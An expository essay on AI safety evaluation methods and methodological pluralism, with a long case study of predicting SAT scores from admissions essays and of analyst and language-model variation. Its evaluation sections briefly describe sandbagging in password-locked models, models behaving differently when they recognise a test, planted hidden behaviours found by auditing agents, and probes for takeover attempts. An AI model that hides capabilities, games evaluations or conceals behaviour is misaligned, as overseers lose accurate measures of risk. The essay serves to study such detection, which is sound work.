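# Can One Advanced Evaluation Method Be Trusted Alone? Comparing AI Safety Findings Across Methods of Differing Opacity

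## Evaluation methods, what makes them opaque, and the question at issue

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could or would do serious harm. The companies that build the models, government institutes and independent groups all run these tests before a release. The methods include exam-style question sets, attempts by human testers to provoke bad behaviour, interviews in which one AI model questions another, and measurements inside the model while it runs. Some are simple enough that any patient reader could check the result, while others are recent, powerful and hard for even specialists to follow. If a model passes the newest of these tests, must it pass the cruder ones too?

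In practice, developers use several evaluation methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes static tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. Developers may use several only because no single method is good enough yet, in which case a better one could eventually replace them all. Social scientists have had a similar dispute about computer analysis of text. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defends methodological pluralism, the view that a field should keep several methods in use and choose among them according to the question. The fallacy in the title is the belief that the method its makers rank best will be best for every question. How far pluralism applies to AI models depends on what the instruments are. An instrument is any procedure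 that turns a model's behaviour or internals into a finding.

### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, by which a capable system is one that would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, for instance whether it deceives. If a model assigns staff to jobs, a capability evaluation would test whether it can work out the most productive allocation, and a propensity evaluation would test whether it tends to give the responsible jobs to men. A model with that bias will produce poor allocations however skilled it is.

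The staffing example comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who also put the difference into mathematics. They start from item response theory, the standard statistical model of exams, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises with ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. A tendency is different, because a model can have too much of it as well as too little. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply in a second curve that falls as θ grows:

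P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits between which the task goes well, and A scales the hill-shaped curve so that its peak is 1. For example, a model might choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model chooses the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. If u goes to infinity, the second curve flattens to 1, leaving the exam formula, so capability is the special case where too much is never a problem. In the experiments, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone.

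How hard a tester should push depends on whether the evaluation measures capability or propensity. In a capability evaluation, the tester wants to find the most the model can do, and so uses elicitation: prompting, tools or training meant to bring out its full ability. Pushing equally hard in a propensity evaluation shows what the model does under pressure, which may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. Ordinary behaviour is also hard to observe in a test because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The scales for measuring propensities are also new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) is still assembling rubrics and test items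 for future research.

Developers have to make both kinds of judgement about the same model. On capability, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On alignment, which is mostly about propensity, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

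### The instruments

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of grading the answers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the examples of GPQA and WMDP, which evaluators use to test chatbots on biology and chemistry. Benchmark scores are easy to compare but also easy to inflate, because the questions may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have trained it specifically to do well on the benchmark.

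In red teaming, people try to break a model's safeguards or provoke behaviour its developer does not want. They can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. Their findings depend on who they are and, as CSET remarks, even on their mood that day, so two exercises are hard to compare.

An automated auditing agent does similar work, but the tester is a language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent a chat connection to the model under investigation and, in most runs, one extra tool. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses about what the model was hiding.

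Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that this text helps distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. The method may be becoming less useful, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

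A linear probe works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. The probe then returns a single score for new text. *Evaluation Techniques*, a textbook chapter, describes "coup probes" that reliably flagged accounts of an AI attempting a takeover, even after translation into other languages.

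A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the same activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, without being given a particular concept to detect. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that switch them on. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found features related to deception, bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

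Fine-tuning for elicitation changes the model itself. The evaluator trains the model further on examples of a task done well, then tests it again, in case prompting missed a skill it already had. *Evaluation Techniques* describes experiments on models that researchers had trained to perform well only when given a password, where a few examples could recover over 90% of the hidden performance. After heavy training, though, a high score may reflect a skill the model learned during the fine-tuning.

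A field trial measures how people perform, usually through an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution, but differences among the participants can be larger. CSET cites a RAND study on planning biological attacks (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) in which participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model did.

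### Access, opacity and flexibility

Access is what an evaluator may see or change in a model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and sees outputs, from white-box access, where the evaluator can also read the activations and weights and fine-tune the model. They place "grey-box" access between the two, with a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Fine-tuning deserves its own category, training-based access, because it changes the model being tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to black-box access.

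Opacity is how hard it is for an outsider to trace why an evaluation method produced a given result. Anyone who reads English can follow a black-box transcript in which a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, but a white-box probe may return a score of 0.93 for "deception" that even its builders cannot explain. Deeper access gives an evaluator more information, but it often makes the result harder for everyone else to check.

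The linear probe has a very simple formula. It is often a logistic regression, one of the methods that Alvero and colleagues present as transparent. But while each weight in a sociologist's regression applies to a named variable, such as household income, a probe's weights apply to unnamed numbers in a long list, so a reader can follow the arithmetic and still learn very little from it.

Alvero and colleagues also cite Burrell, who attributes opacity to deliberate secrecy, users' lack of the technical training to follow a method, and the complexity of the method itself. All three can affect a probe that a company runs in-house. Secrecy also links opacity to access, since an outsider without access to the activations cannot rerun the probe, however well the company documents it.

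Readable output can mislead too. One white-box tool in AuditBench adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make it more honest. The steered model answers in plain English, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that such models often confess to misalignment they do not have. Auditing agents have a milder problem. Their conversations can be inspected, but another language model chooses the questions and infers a verdict from the answers.

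Flexibility is the range of patterns a method can fit or find. A benchmark covers the questions on its list, while a good red team can try anything its members think of. In text analysis, Alvero and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more flexible methods are harder to interpret. That pattern holds much less consistently among AI evaluations. A linear probe is rigid but opaque, while red teaming is flexible and fairly easy to follow. Neither opacity nor flexibility has an agreed scale, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

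| Instrument | Access | Opacity | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Black-box | Low, if the questions are public | Low: fixed questions |
| Red teaming | Usually black-box | Low to medium: readable transcripts, personal choices of what to try | High |
| Automated auditing agent | Black-box, or white-box with extra tools | Medium: readable transcripts, a language model's verdict | High |
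| Reading written reasoning | Black-box, if the developer shows the text | Low on its face, though the text may be incomplete | Medium |
| Linear probe | White-box | High: a score from unnamed numbers | Low: one concept per probe |
| Sparse autoencoder | White-box | High: the labels are researchers' interpretations | High |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | Training-based | Medium: a plain score, an unclear change inside the model | Medium: needs a chosen task |
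| Field trial | Black-box | Low: a comparison of two groups | Low: one task, chosen beforehand |

### Three meanings of "most advanced"

People who call an evaluation method the most advanced may mean that it is the newest, that it scored highest when researchers compared methods, or that it has the deepest access to the model. These meanings are easy to confuse, for example by assuming that the newest method must also be the most accurate.

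In AuditBench, the most effective tool was a black-box one that relied on one of the oldest uses of a language model, continuing raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measured how often their auditing agent identified the behaviour with different tools. With only chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0% by having a helper model write many openings for the model under investigation to continue. Among the newest tools was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. It has far deeper access and helped on some models, but no white-box tool matched the best black-box ones. This ranking comes from one auditing agent on models with deliberately planted behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that results on one type of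 target often fail to carry over to others.

European regulation makes the vocabulary even more confusing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. "The state of the art" would then mean an intermediate level of access, whereas the computer scientists whom Alvero and colleagues describe use it to mean whatever scored highest on the latest benchmark.

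### How much a clean result is worth

An evaluation gives a clean result when it finds no dangerous ability or behaviour. How reassuring that result is depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting it if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of getting it if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more reassuring the result is.

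Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a tool catches 58 of them, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, while raising a false alarm on 10% of the 900 safe models. Then 42 dangerous models and 810 safe ones get a clean result. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.42/0.90, or about 0.47, and the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous falls from 10% to 42/852, or 4.9%. With the plain chat agent, which has a 35.5% success rate, and the same false alarm rate, the ratio is 0.72 and the chance is 7.4%. The better tool is worth having, but about half of the original risk remains after a clean result.

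The 10% false-alarm rate is invented because AuditBench does not provide a real one. All 56 of its models had a hidden behavior, and the agent always submitted ten guesses, so the experiment cannot show how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that had none. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires that rate as well as the success rate.

If the same model passes both instruments and their mistakes are unrelated, the ratios multiply (0.47 × 0.72 ≈ 0.33) and the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 3.6%. If the cruder instrument instead misses every dangerous model that the better one missed, its clean result adds no reassurance and the chance stays at about 5%.

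## The state-of-the-art fallacy: a study of college admissions essays

Alvero and colleagues built their case for pluralism around a rerun of earlier research. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) had found that fairly simple computer analysis of college application essays could predict the writers' scores on the SAT, the standardized test long used in American admissions. Four years later, Alvero and a new team published attempts to beat that result with more sophisticated methods. Most did worse, and one popular method found almost nothing.

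### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer scientists call a method the state of the art when it makes the most accurate predictions on a shared benchmark.
2. Social scientists usually want something else, such as an account of how groups differ and why.
3. So the top-ranked method may not suit a social scientist's question.

On the first premise, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a predictive benchmark into four parts: something to predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard. None of these requires the winning model to be understandable. Netflix held a contest to improve on the linear models behind its film recommendations. The winning entry combined many algorithms, and nobody minded that it explained little about viewers. The rankings can also be fragile. *Position*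 (2026), a critique of how machine-learning researchers judge one another's work, cites evidence that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the merits of the method.

The second premise concerns how researchers use a method. A sociologist who fits a linear regression can see the direction and size of each variable's association with the outcome and compare them with decades of earlier regressions. An engineer building a large system often just needs a component that works, and a shared benchmark saves testing every candidate. Social scientists, by contrast, tend to apply one tool to one dataset, so the choice of tool can decide what they find.

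The conclusion is only that the top-ranked method may not be suitable, which few people would deny. It is harder to establish how often the method is unsuitable and whether researchers really believe it will always be suitable. Alvero and colleagues describe pressures toward that belief more than they show that researchers hold it. The label "state of the art" carries prestige from a high-status field, and sociologists can benefit professionally from using methods with that label. Of 31 leading American sociology departments, 21 offer a graduate course in computational methods but only 10 teach text analysis, so many students probably learn it from computer scientists. However, Alvero and colleagues say they have no particular paper in mind as an example of the fallacy.

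Other evidence is mixed on how common the fallacy is. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 the use of deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole, in the social sciences as elsewhere, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or lagged behind. The growth could reflect fashion or the usefulness of deep learning. Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Sociological Research*, surveyed sociologists and found little trust in the output of generative AI, even among frequent users, which suggests that these sociologists do not assume the newest tool is best for everything.

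### Flexibility and interpretability

The argument rests on the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. Alvero and colleagues imagine that applicants who write about either overcoming adversity or international travel tend to have higher SAT scores, but that those who write about both tend to have lower ones. A plain linear model would miss this because it gives each subject one fixed effect. A more flexible model could capture it, but then no single number would describe the effect of writing about travel. A model flexible enough to fit almost anything will also fit chance patterns in its training data.

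Whether a more flexible model is more accurate depends on the problem. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) separates noisy problems from non-noisy ones. Complex neural networks dominate on non-noisy problems, such as labelling a photograph of a chair, where the right label is always "chair". Most social and medical outcomes are noisy, since two people with identical records can end up differently. Noise makes complex models generalize badly, which leads analysts to choose simpler ones. It also leaves many different models about equally accurate, and Rudin argues that some of these are likely to be simple. In Rudin's own example, predicting manhole fires in New York, no complex method beat logistic regression, and power engineers could read the regression well enough to spot faults in the data.

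Simpler models can perform slightly worse, though. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black-box model with an interpretable one using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box scored 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, where opaque models also performed better by a limited margin.

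Predicting SAT scores from essays has features of both of Rudin's kinds of problem. The outcome is noisy, because an essay does not determine its author's score, but the input is language, which neural networks excel at processing. So a simple formula might be enough to predict the scores, while a complex model could still help with the earlier step of turning essays into numbers.

### Study 1: predicting SAT scores

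The study used 238,892 essays by 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. Each applicant wrote four essays of up to 350 words. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues merged each applicant's essays into one document and turned it into numbers in two ways.

A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. If "baseball", "bat" and "glove" often appear together, the model groups them into a topic without anyone defining it beforehand. It then describes each document as a mixture of topics, perhaps 10% baseball and 5% family. The researchers used a correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, with 70 topics. Essays heavy in a topic they named "Seeking answers" (question, book, research) tended to come from applicants with high SAT scores, while those heavy in "Time management" tended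 to come from applicants with low scores.

A word-count dictionary is simpler still. The software, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, counts words and punctuation in categories that psychologists defined beforehand, such as pronouns, verbs or words about family. It produced 89 measures of style. Applicants who used more commas and longer words tended to have higher scores.

The researchers put these measures into a linear regression. They fitted it on 90% of the applicants, predicted the scores of the other 10%, and repeated the process until every tenth had had its turn. Their main yardstick was

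R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is an applicant's real score, ŷ the predicted score and ȳ the average score. Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average for everyone gives 0. With topics alone, R² was 0.486 and the typical error (the root mean square error) was about 125 points. Those two figures imply that guessing the average would be off by about 174 points.

For the rerun, Alvero and colleagues changed both how they turned text into numbers and how they made predictions from those numbers. Word embeddings represent each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The older embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe, give a word the same list wherever it appears, while BERT gives "bank" different lists in sentences about rivers and about money. For prediction, the team tried XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting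 the errors of those before it, so it can detect interactions like the one between adversity and travel. They also trained neural networks on the sequence of words. The best convolutional network, which slides filters along the text to detect phrases and longer passages, had 484,200 adjustable parameters.

| Text turned into | Prediction by | R² | Typical error (SAT points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and dictionary counts | Linear regression | 0.526 | not given |
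| Topics | XGBoost | 0.495 | 125 |
| Topics | Linear regression | 0.486 | 125 |
| Separate topics for each essay prompt | Average of several predictions | 0.44 | not given |
| Dictionary counts | Linear regression | 0.436 | 131 |
| Sequence of Word2Vec embeddings | Convolutional neural network | about 0.33* | 143 |
| BERTopic clusters | Linear regression or XGBoost | 0.05 to 0.06 | about 170* |
| Nothing | Guessing the average | 0 | about 174* |

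*Calculated from the published figures.

XGBoost slightly outperformed linear regression on the same topics, raising R² by 0.009, which could make it the new state of the art on a leaderboard. Alvero and colleagues judge the gain too small to justify a less readable model. That seems right for most purposes, but it depends on how much accuracy matters, which can't be determined from the data. Adding the dictionary to the topic model raised R² by 0.040, more than four times as much. The average correlation between topics and dictionary counts was almost zero, so the two older methods measured different things and each contributed information the other lacked.

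Alvero and colleagues were surprised that embeddings did badly despite supplying more predictors, since extra predictors "always increase" R². This is true when a linear regression is scored on the data used to fit it. On new applicants, extra predictors can easily make predictions worse, because the model fits coincidences that do not recur. In the 2021 results, the 89 dictionary measures had already performed worse than the 70 topics. The embeddings' poor performance is therefore less surprising than it sounds, though it is still a real result about these essays.

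### The near-zero result from BERTopic

BERTopic's result is the most striking in the table. Its author, Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes three steps. A language model turns each document into an embedding. The software then compresses the embeddings and groups documents that lie close together, treating each group as a topic. Finally it labels each group with its most distinctive words, giving word *t* in group *c* the weight

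W = tf(t,c) × log(1 + A / tf(t)),

where tf(t,c) is how often the word occurs in the group, tf(t) is how often it occurs in all groups, and A is the average number of words per group. A word scores highly if it is common in one group and rare elsewhere.

A researcher who had used only BERTopic would have predicted SAT scores with a typical error of about 170 points, against 174 for ignoring the essays altogether. They would naturally have concluded that admissions essays contain almost no information about test scores. Alvero and colleagues suggest that such a researcher might well have dropped the project without publishing the result. Running a word count as well would easily have exposed the mistake. It is one of the crudest methods available, yet it gives an R² of 0.436 on the same essays, which shows that the near-zero result reflected BERTopic rather than the essays.

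Part of the explanation may be that BERTopic assumes each document has a single topic, a limitation Grootendorst had pointed out. Applicants answered four different prompts, and a topic model can record that one person wrote about physics, a grandmother and a part-time job. Alvero and colleagues tried to relax the assumption by using each essay's probability of belonging to every group, but Grootendorst warns that this only partly solves the problem.

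BERTopic also fits the first premise poorly, because its reputation never rested on predicting anything about authors. Grootendorst compared it with rivals on coherence (whether a topic's leading words tend to occur together) and diversity (how little the topics repeat one another's words). Even there, it had the highest coherence on only one of three datasets, a collection of Donald Trump's tweets. So the result shows the slightly broader point that a good score for one quality can reveal very little about another, not that the best predictor on a benchmark failed to predict elsewhere.

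This comparison only partly supports keeping many methods. Alvero and colleagues chose the best method by predictive accuracy, as a leaderboard would, but measured it on their own data. A defender of the single best method could accept every number in the table and still argue that researchers should test several methods on their own problem and keep only the winner. The gain from combining topics with the dictionary is a better argument for pluralism, because the weaker method still contributed. Trying many methods also carries a risk, since the best of twenty scores will partly reflect luck. Alvero and colleagues accept that the practice can look like cherry-picking, but think it is better than letting one method dominate. A final test on essays that weren't used to choose the method would remove most of this concern.

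### When the newer method wins

The team ran these analyses in 2020, so the "state of the art" in study 1 is now several generations old. They cannot update the comparison because the original essays no longer exist. Research on other essays suggests that an update might have changed the ranking.

Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used essays that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11 on the theme "Imagine you are 25". The essays averaged about 250 words, compared with roughly 1,400 for a Californian applicant's four essays together. Wolfram used an OpenAI language model to turn them into embeddings of 1,536 numbers, added more than 500 older measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability and errors, and used an ensemble of prediction methods to find the best combination. For children outside the training data, the ensemble predicted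 reading ability at age 11 with an R² of 0.59 and mathematical ability with an R² of 0.55. Adding the older measures to the embeddings improved the predictions only marginally. Embeddings from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, predicted less accurately than the newer OpenAI embeddings.

These figures can't be compared directly with the Californian ones. A whole birth cohort varies more in ability than a pool of university applicants, which makes a high R² easier to reach, and the tests were different. Wolfram's older measures also did not include a topic model, the strongest of the older methods in California. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for older tools. It fits Rudin's argument, which suggests that complexity helps with reading the text and matters less afterwards. Within Wolfram's ensemble, plain linear regression was one of the two most heavily weighted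 methods for nearly every outcome. Embeddings are harder to explain, however. A sociologist can tell a school that applicants who write about physics tend to score well, but can't say anything equivalent about a single number in an embedding, and Wolfram concedes that prediction alone does not explain why the essays are so informative.

Alvero and colleagues anticipated evidence like this. They warn against a "state-of-the-art-fallacy fallacy", the assumption that the latest methods will never work, and admit that they may have been about to try the right model. They ask that newer methods beat a simple baseline and that researchers weigh any improvement against its drawbacks. They don't claim that topic models with linear regression are the best way to study such essays.

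### Study 2: essays written by language models

In the second study, Alvero and colleagues asked whether model-written essays could replace real ones, which are hard to obtain. Some social scientists hope to use language models in place of human subjects, a practice known as silicon sampling. Alvero and colleagues gave the University of California's prompts to four models and collected 101,076 essays. They trained classifiers on the dictionary measures of half the human essays to predict whether an applicant had a college-educated parent, had an above-median grade average or attended a private school. They then applied these classifiers to the model-written essays.

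| | Actual share of human applicants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Small | Classifier's accuracy on humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College-educated parent | 51% | 90% | 77% | 88% | 74% | 71% |
| Above-median grades | 50% | 15% | 50% | 7% | 39% | 65% |
| Private school | 14% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 84% | 63% |

Alvero and colleagues conclude that the models write like applicants from privileged backgrounds. An experimenter who used the models' essays as neutral samples would unknowingly introduce a class bias.

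The classifiers provide only weak support for the exact percentages. The one for school type was right 63% of the time, whereas always answering "public" would have been right 86% of the time. It must therefore have labelled many public-school applicants as private, and its accuracy implies that it put between 23% and 51% of human essays in the private category. That range, not the true 14%, is the fair baseline for the models' 61% to 95%. The models' essays still tilt towards private schools after this correction, though the tilt may be small for Claude 3 Haiku.

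A deeper problem is that a classifier trained on teenagers' essays has to give every essay one of two labels, even if the text resembles neither group. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) found that model-written admissions essays were linguistically distinct from human ones, and that telling the model to write as a person of a particular background did little to change this. The odd profile in the table, with educated parents and poor grades, may therefore be partly an artifact of machine prose. This is another reason to think that synthetic essays are poor substitutes for human ones in experiments.

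None of this tests language models as tools for analysing text, which was the subject of study 1. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used one this way. They had a language model grade essays for a master's programme on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and commitment to public service, and weighted the grades to match the ratings of five admissions officers. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings. Although the model is opaque, people can read its rubric. For instance, an essay with no more than one surface error gets full marks for grammar. An opaque method can therefore give judgements that people can check against the essay. Isley and colleagues did not compare the model with a topic model or a word count, so their study does not show whether these simpler tools would have done as well.

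### Accurate predictions and stable conclusions

Study 1 compares how well methods predict, not whether they lead to the same conclusion about the world. Linear regression and XGBoost predicted SAT scores about equally well from the same topics, but they could still identify different topics as important. The statistician Leo Breiman, whom Rudin discusses, named this the Rashomon effect, in which two models fit the same data equally well but give different explanations of what produced it.

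One conclusion of the 2021 research would have been worth testing in this way. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues reported that essays were more closely tied to household income than SAT scores were, which matters to universities that drop the SAT on fairness grounds. Topics predicted income with an R² of 0.161 and dictionary counts with 0.129, against 0.119 for the SAT. The conclusion held under both methods, though only narrowly with the dictionary. The later team reran only the prediction of SAT scores. If BERTopic had done as badly on income as it did on test scores, a researcher relying on it would have reported the opposite, that essays are less closely tied to income than SAT scores are. Measuring how often conclusions reverse like this requires a different kind of research, such as multiverse and many-analyst studies, which apply many defensible analyses to one question.

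## Checking a social-science conclusion across methods, analysts and models

Social scientists have several ways of checking whether a conclusion still holds when the data, method or analyst changes, and these are easy to confuse.

Researchers can check the claim that immigration makes the public less willing to support welfare spending in four ways. In a replication, they repeat an earlier study on new data, such as a later survey. In a multiverse analysis, they reanalyse the original survey using every defensible combination of choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the share of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, whether to measure support for pensions or for unemployment benefits, and whether to adjust for income. A many-analyst study also uses one survey, but independent teams each decide how to analyse it. In triangulation, researchers study the question using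 methods with different weaknesses, such as a survey, long interviews, and a comparison of towns that received refugees with similar towns that did not. Survey respondents may hide their views, interviewees are few, and the towns may differ in ways nobody recorded, but none of these faults would explain the same result from all three methods.

Pluralism permits all of these checks. A field that accepted only its top-ranked method could still replicate its studies, but it would have little use for the other checks.

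The National Academies' *Case Studies of Triangulation Across Epidemiology Studies* describes research that found similar links between diesel exhaust and lung cancer in truck drivers and railway workers. The two groups differ in lifestyle and in what else they breathe in, so these factors probably do not explain the link. Studies of power lines and childhood leukaemia, by contrast, have tended to share designs and populations, which leaves them open to the same biases and makes their agreement weaker evidence.

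Replication is harder to define when the method is a language model. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that a model's data analysis differed between runs with identical settings. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes counting such a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, rather than the same output.

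### How often a second analysis agrees

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams, with 161 researchers between them, to test the immigration claim using the same cross-country survey data. Of the researchers, 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the topic or a relevant method. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects of immigration on support for social policy to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues had recorded every step of each team's work, expecting the records to explain the spread, but the teams' design choices explained very little of it.

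Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. They could choose from two measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, covering jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. If immigration lowers support for unemployment benefits but raises support for public healthcare, two teams can report opposite effects and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the design, but it does not refute Engzell's point. Some of the spread in results may reflect a vague question, which is easier to fix than unreliable methods.

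A vague question can produce a large spread of answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI coding agents analyse ten years of trading in one stock-market fund. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variance in the answers. Both answers can be correct, since fewer shares can be worth more dollars if the price rises.

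Breznau and colleagues studied one broad hypothesis, so their result does not show how fragile a typical finding is. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a better idea, because it covers a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each study. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes were less stable, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate and 57% within 0.2. Outright reversals seem to be rare, but relying on the exact size of a published effect is quite risky.

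### Changing the tool that reads the text

Researchers who study text must also choose a tool to turn it into data. One of the simplest is a sentiment dictionary, which counts positive and negative words. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Chan and colleagues (2021), who identified 37 dictionaries for measuring sentiment in news articles. Switching dictionaries could substantially change the size of a finding, and even its direction. Anyone can see which words a dictionary counts, so even a completely transparent method can give a fragile conclusion.

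The same problem arises when researchers use language models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for cases where a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a false conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. The team took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as marking sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models relabel texts that humans had already labelled, using five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

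They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. If the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and the model's labels did not, the model had missed an effect. If only the model's labels showed one, it was a false positive. Sometimes both were significant but pointed in opposite directions. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

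risk = (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + reversal rate) / 2.

| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

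Larger models made fewer errors, with diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by almost 14 points, and going to 70 billion lowered it by 5 more. But nearly all of the improvement came from missing and reversing fewer real effects. The largest Llama model produced false positives about as often as the smallest. Among the other families of open models, the false positive rate fell with size in two and rose in one.

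Random labels produced far fewer false positives than GPT-4o because random mistakes shrink the differences between groups and rarely create new ones. A language model's mistakes can be more common in one group than another. For example, a model that takes every mention of tax to be right-wing will find extra right-wing sentences in whichever party's manifesto talks more about tax. A high accuracy score does not rule this out, because it does not show whether the mistakes are concentrated in one group. On one task, labels with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

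Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels without a language model kept false positives to around 10%. This comparison favours the humans because the experiment treated the full set of human labels as the truth, so a random sample of them could differ from it only through sampling error. The team had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. A conclusion counted as wrong whenever it fell on the other side of the significance threshold, so some errors reflected only small differences. Error rates approached 70% near the threshold but remained substantial far from it.

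The best model in the experiment, GPT-4o, is now several generations old, so 31% is not a good estimate of the risk with current models. Most of the evidence on newer models concerns whole analyses, not labels. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports on language models reanalysing 180 published studies. The models produced a usable estimate for 169, and 24% of those estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. The results were similar with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1. Human reanalysts reached 34% by the same criterion, but on a different set of studies.

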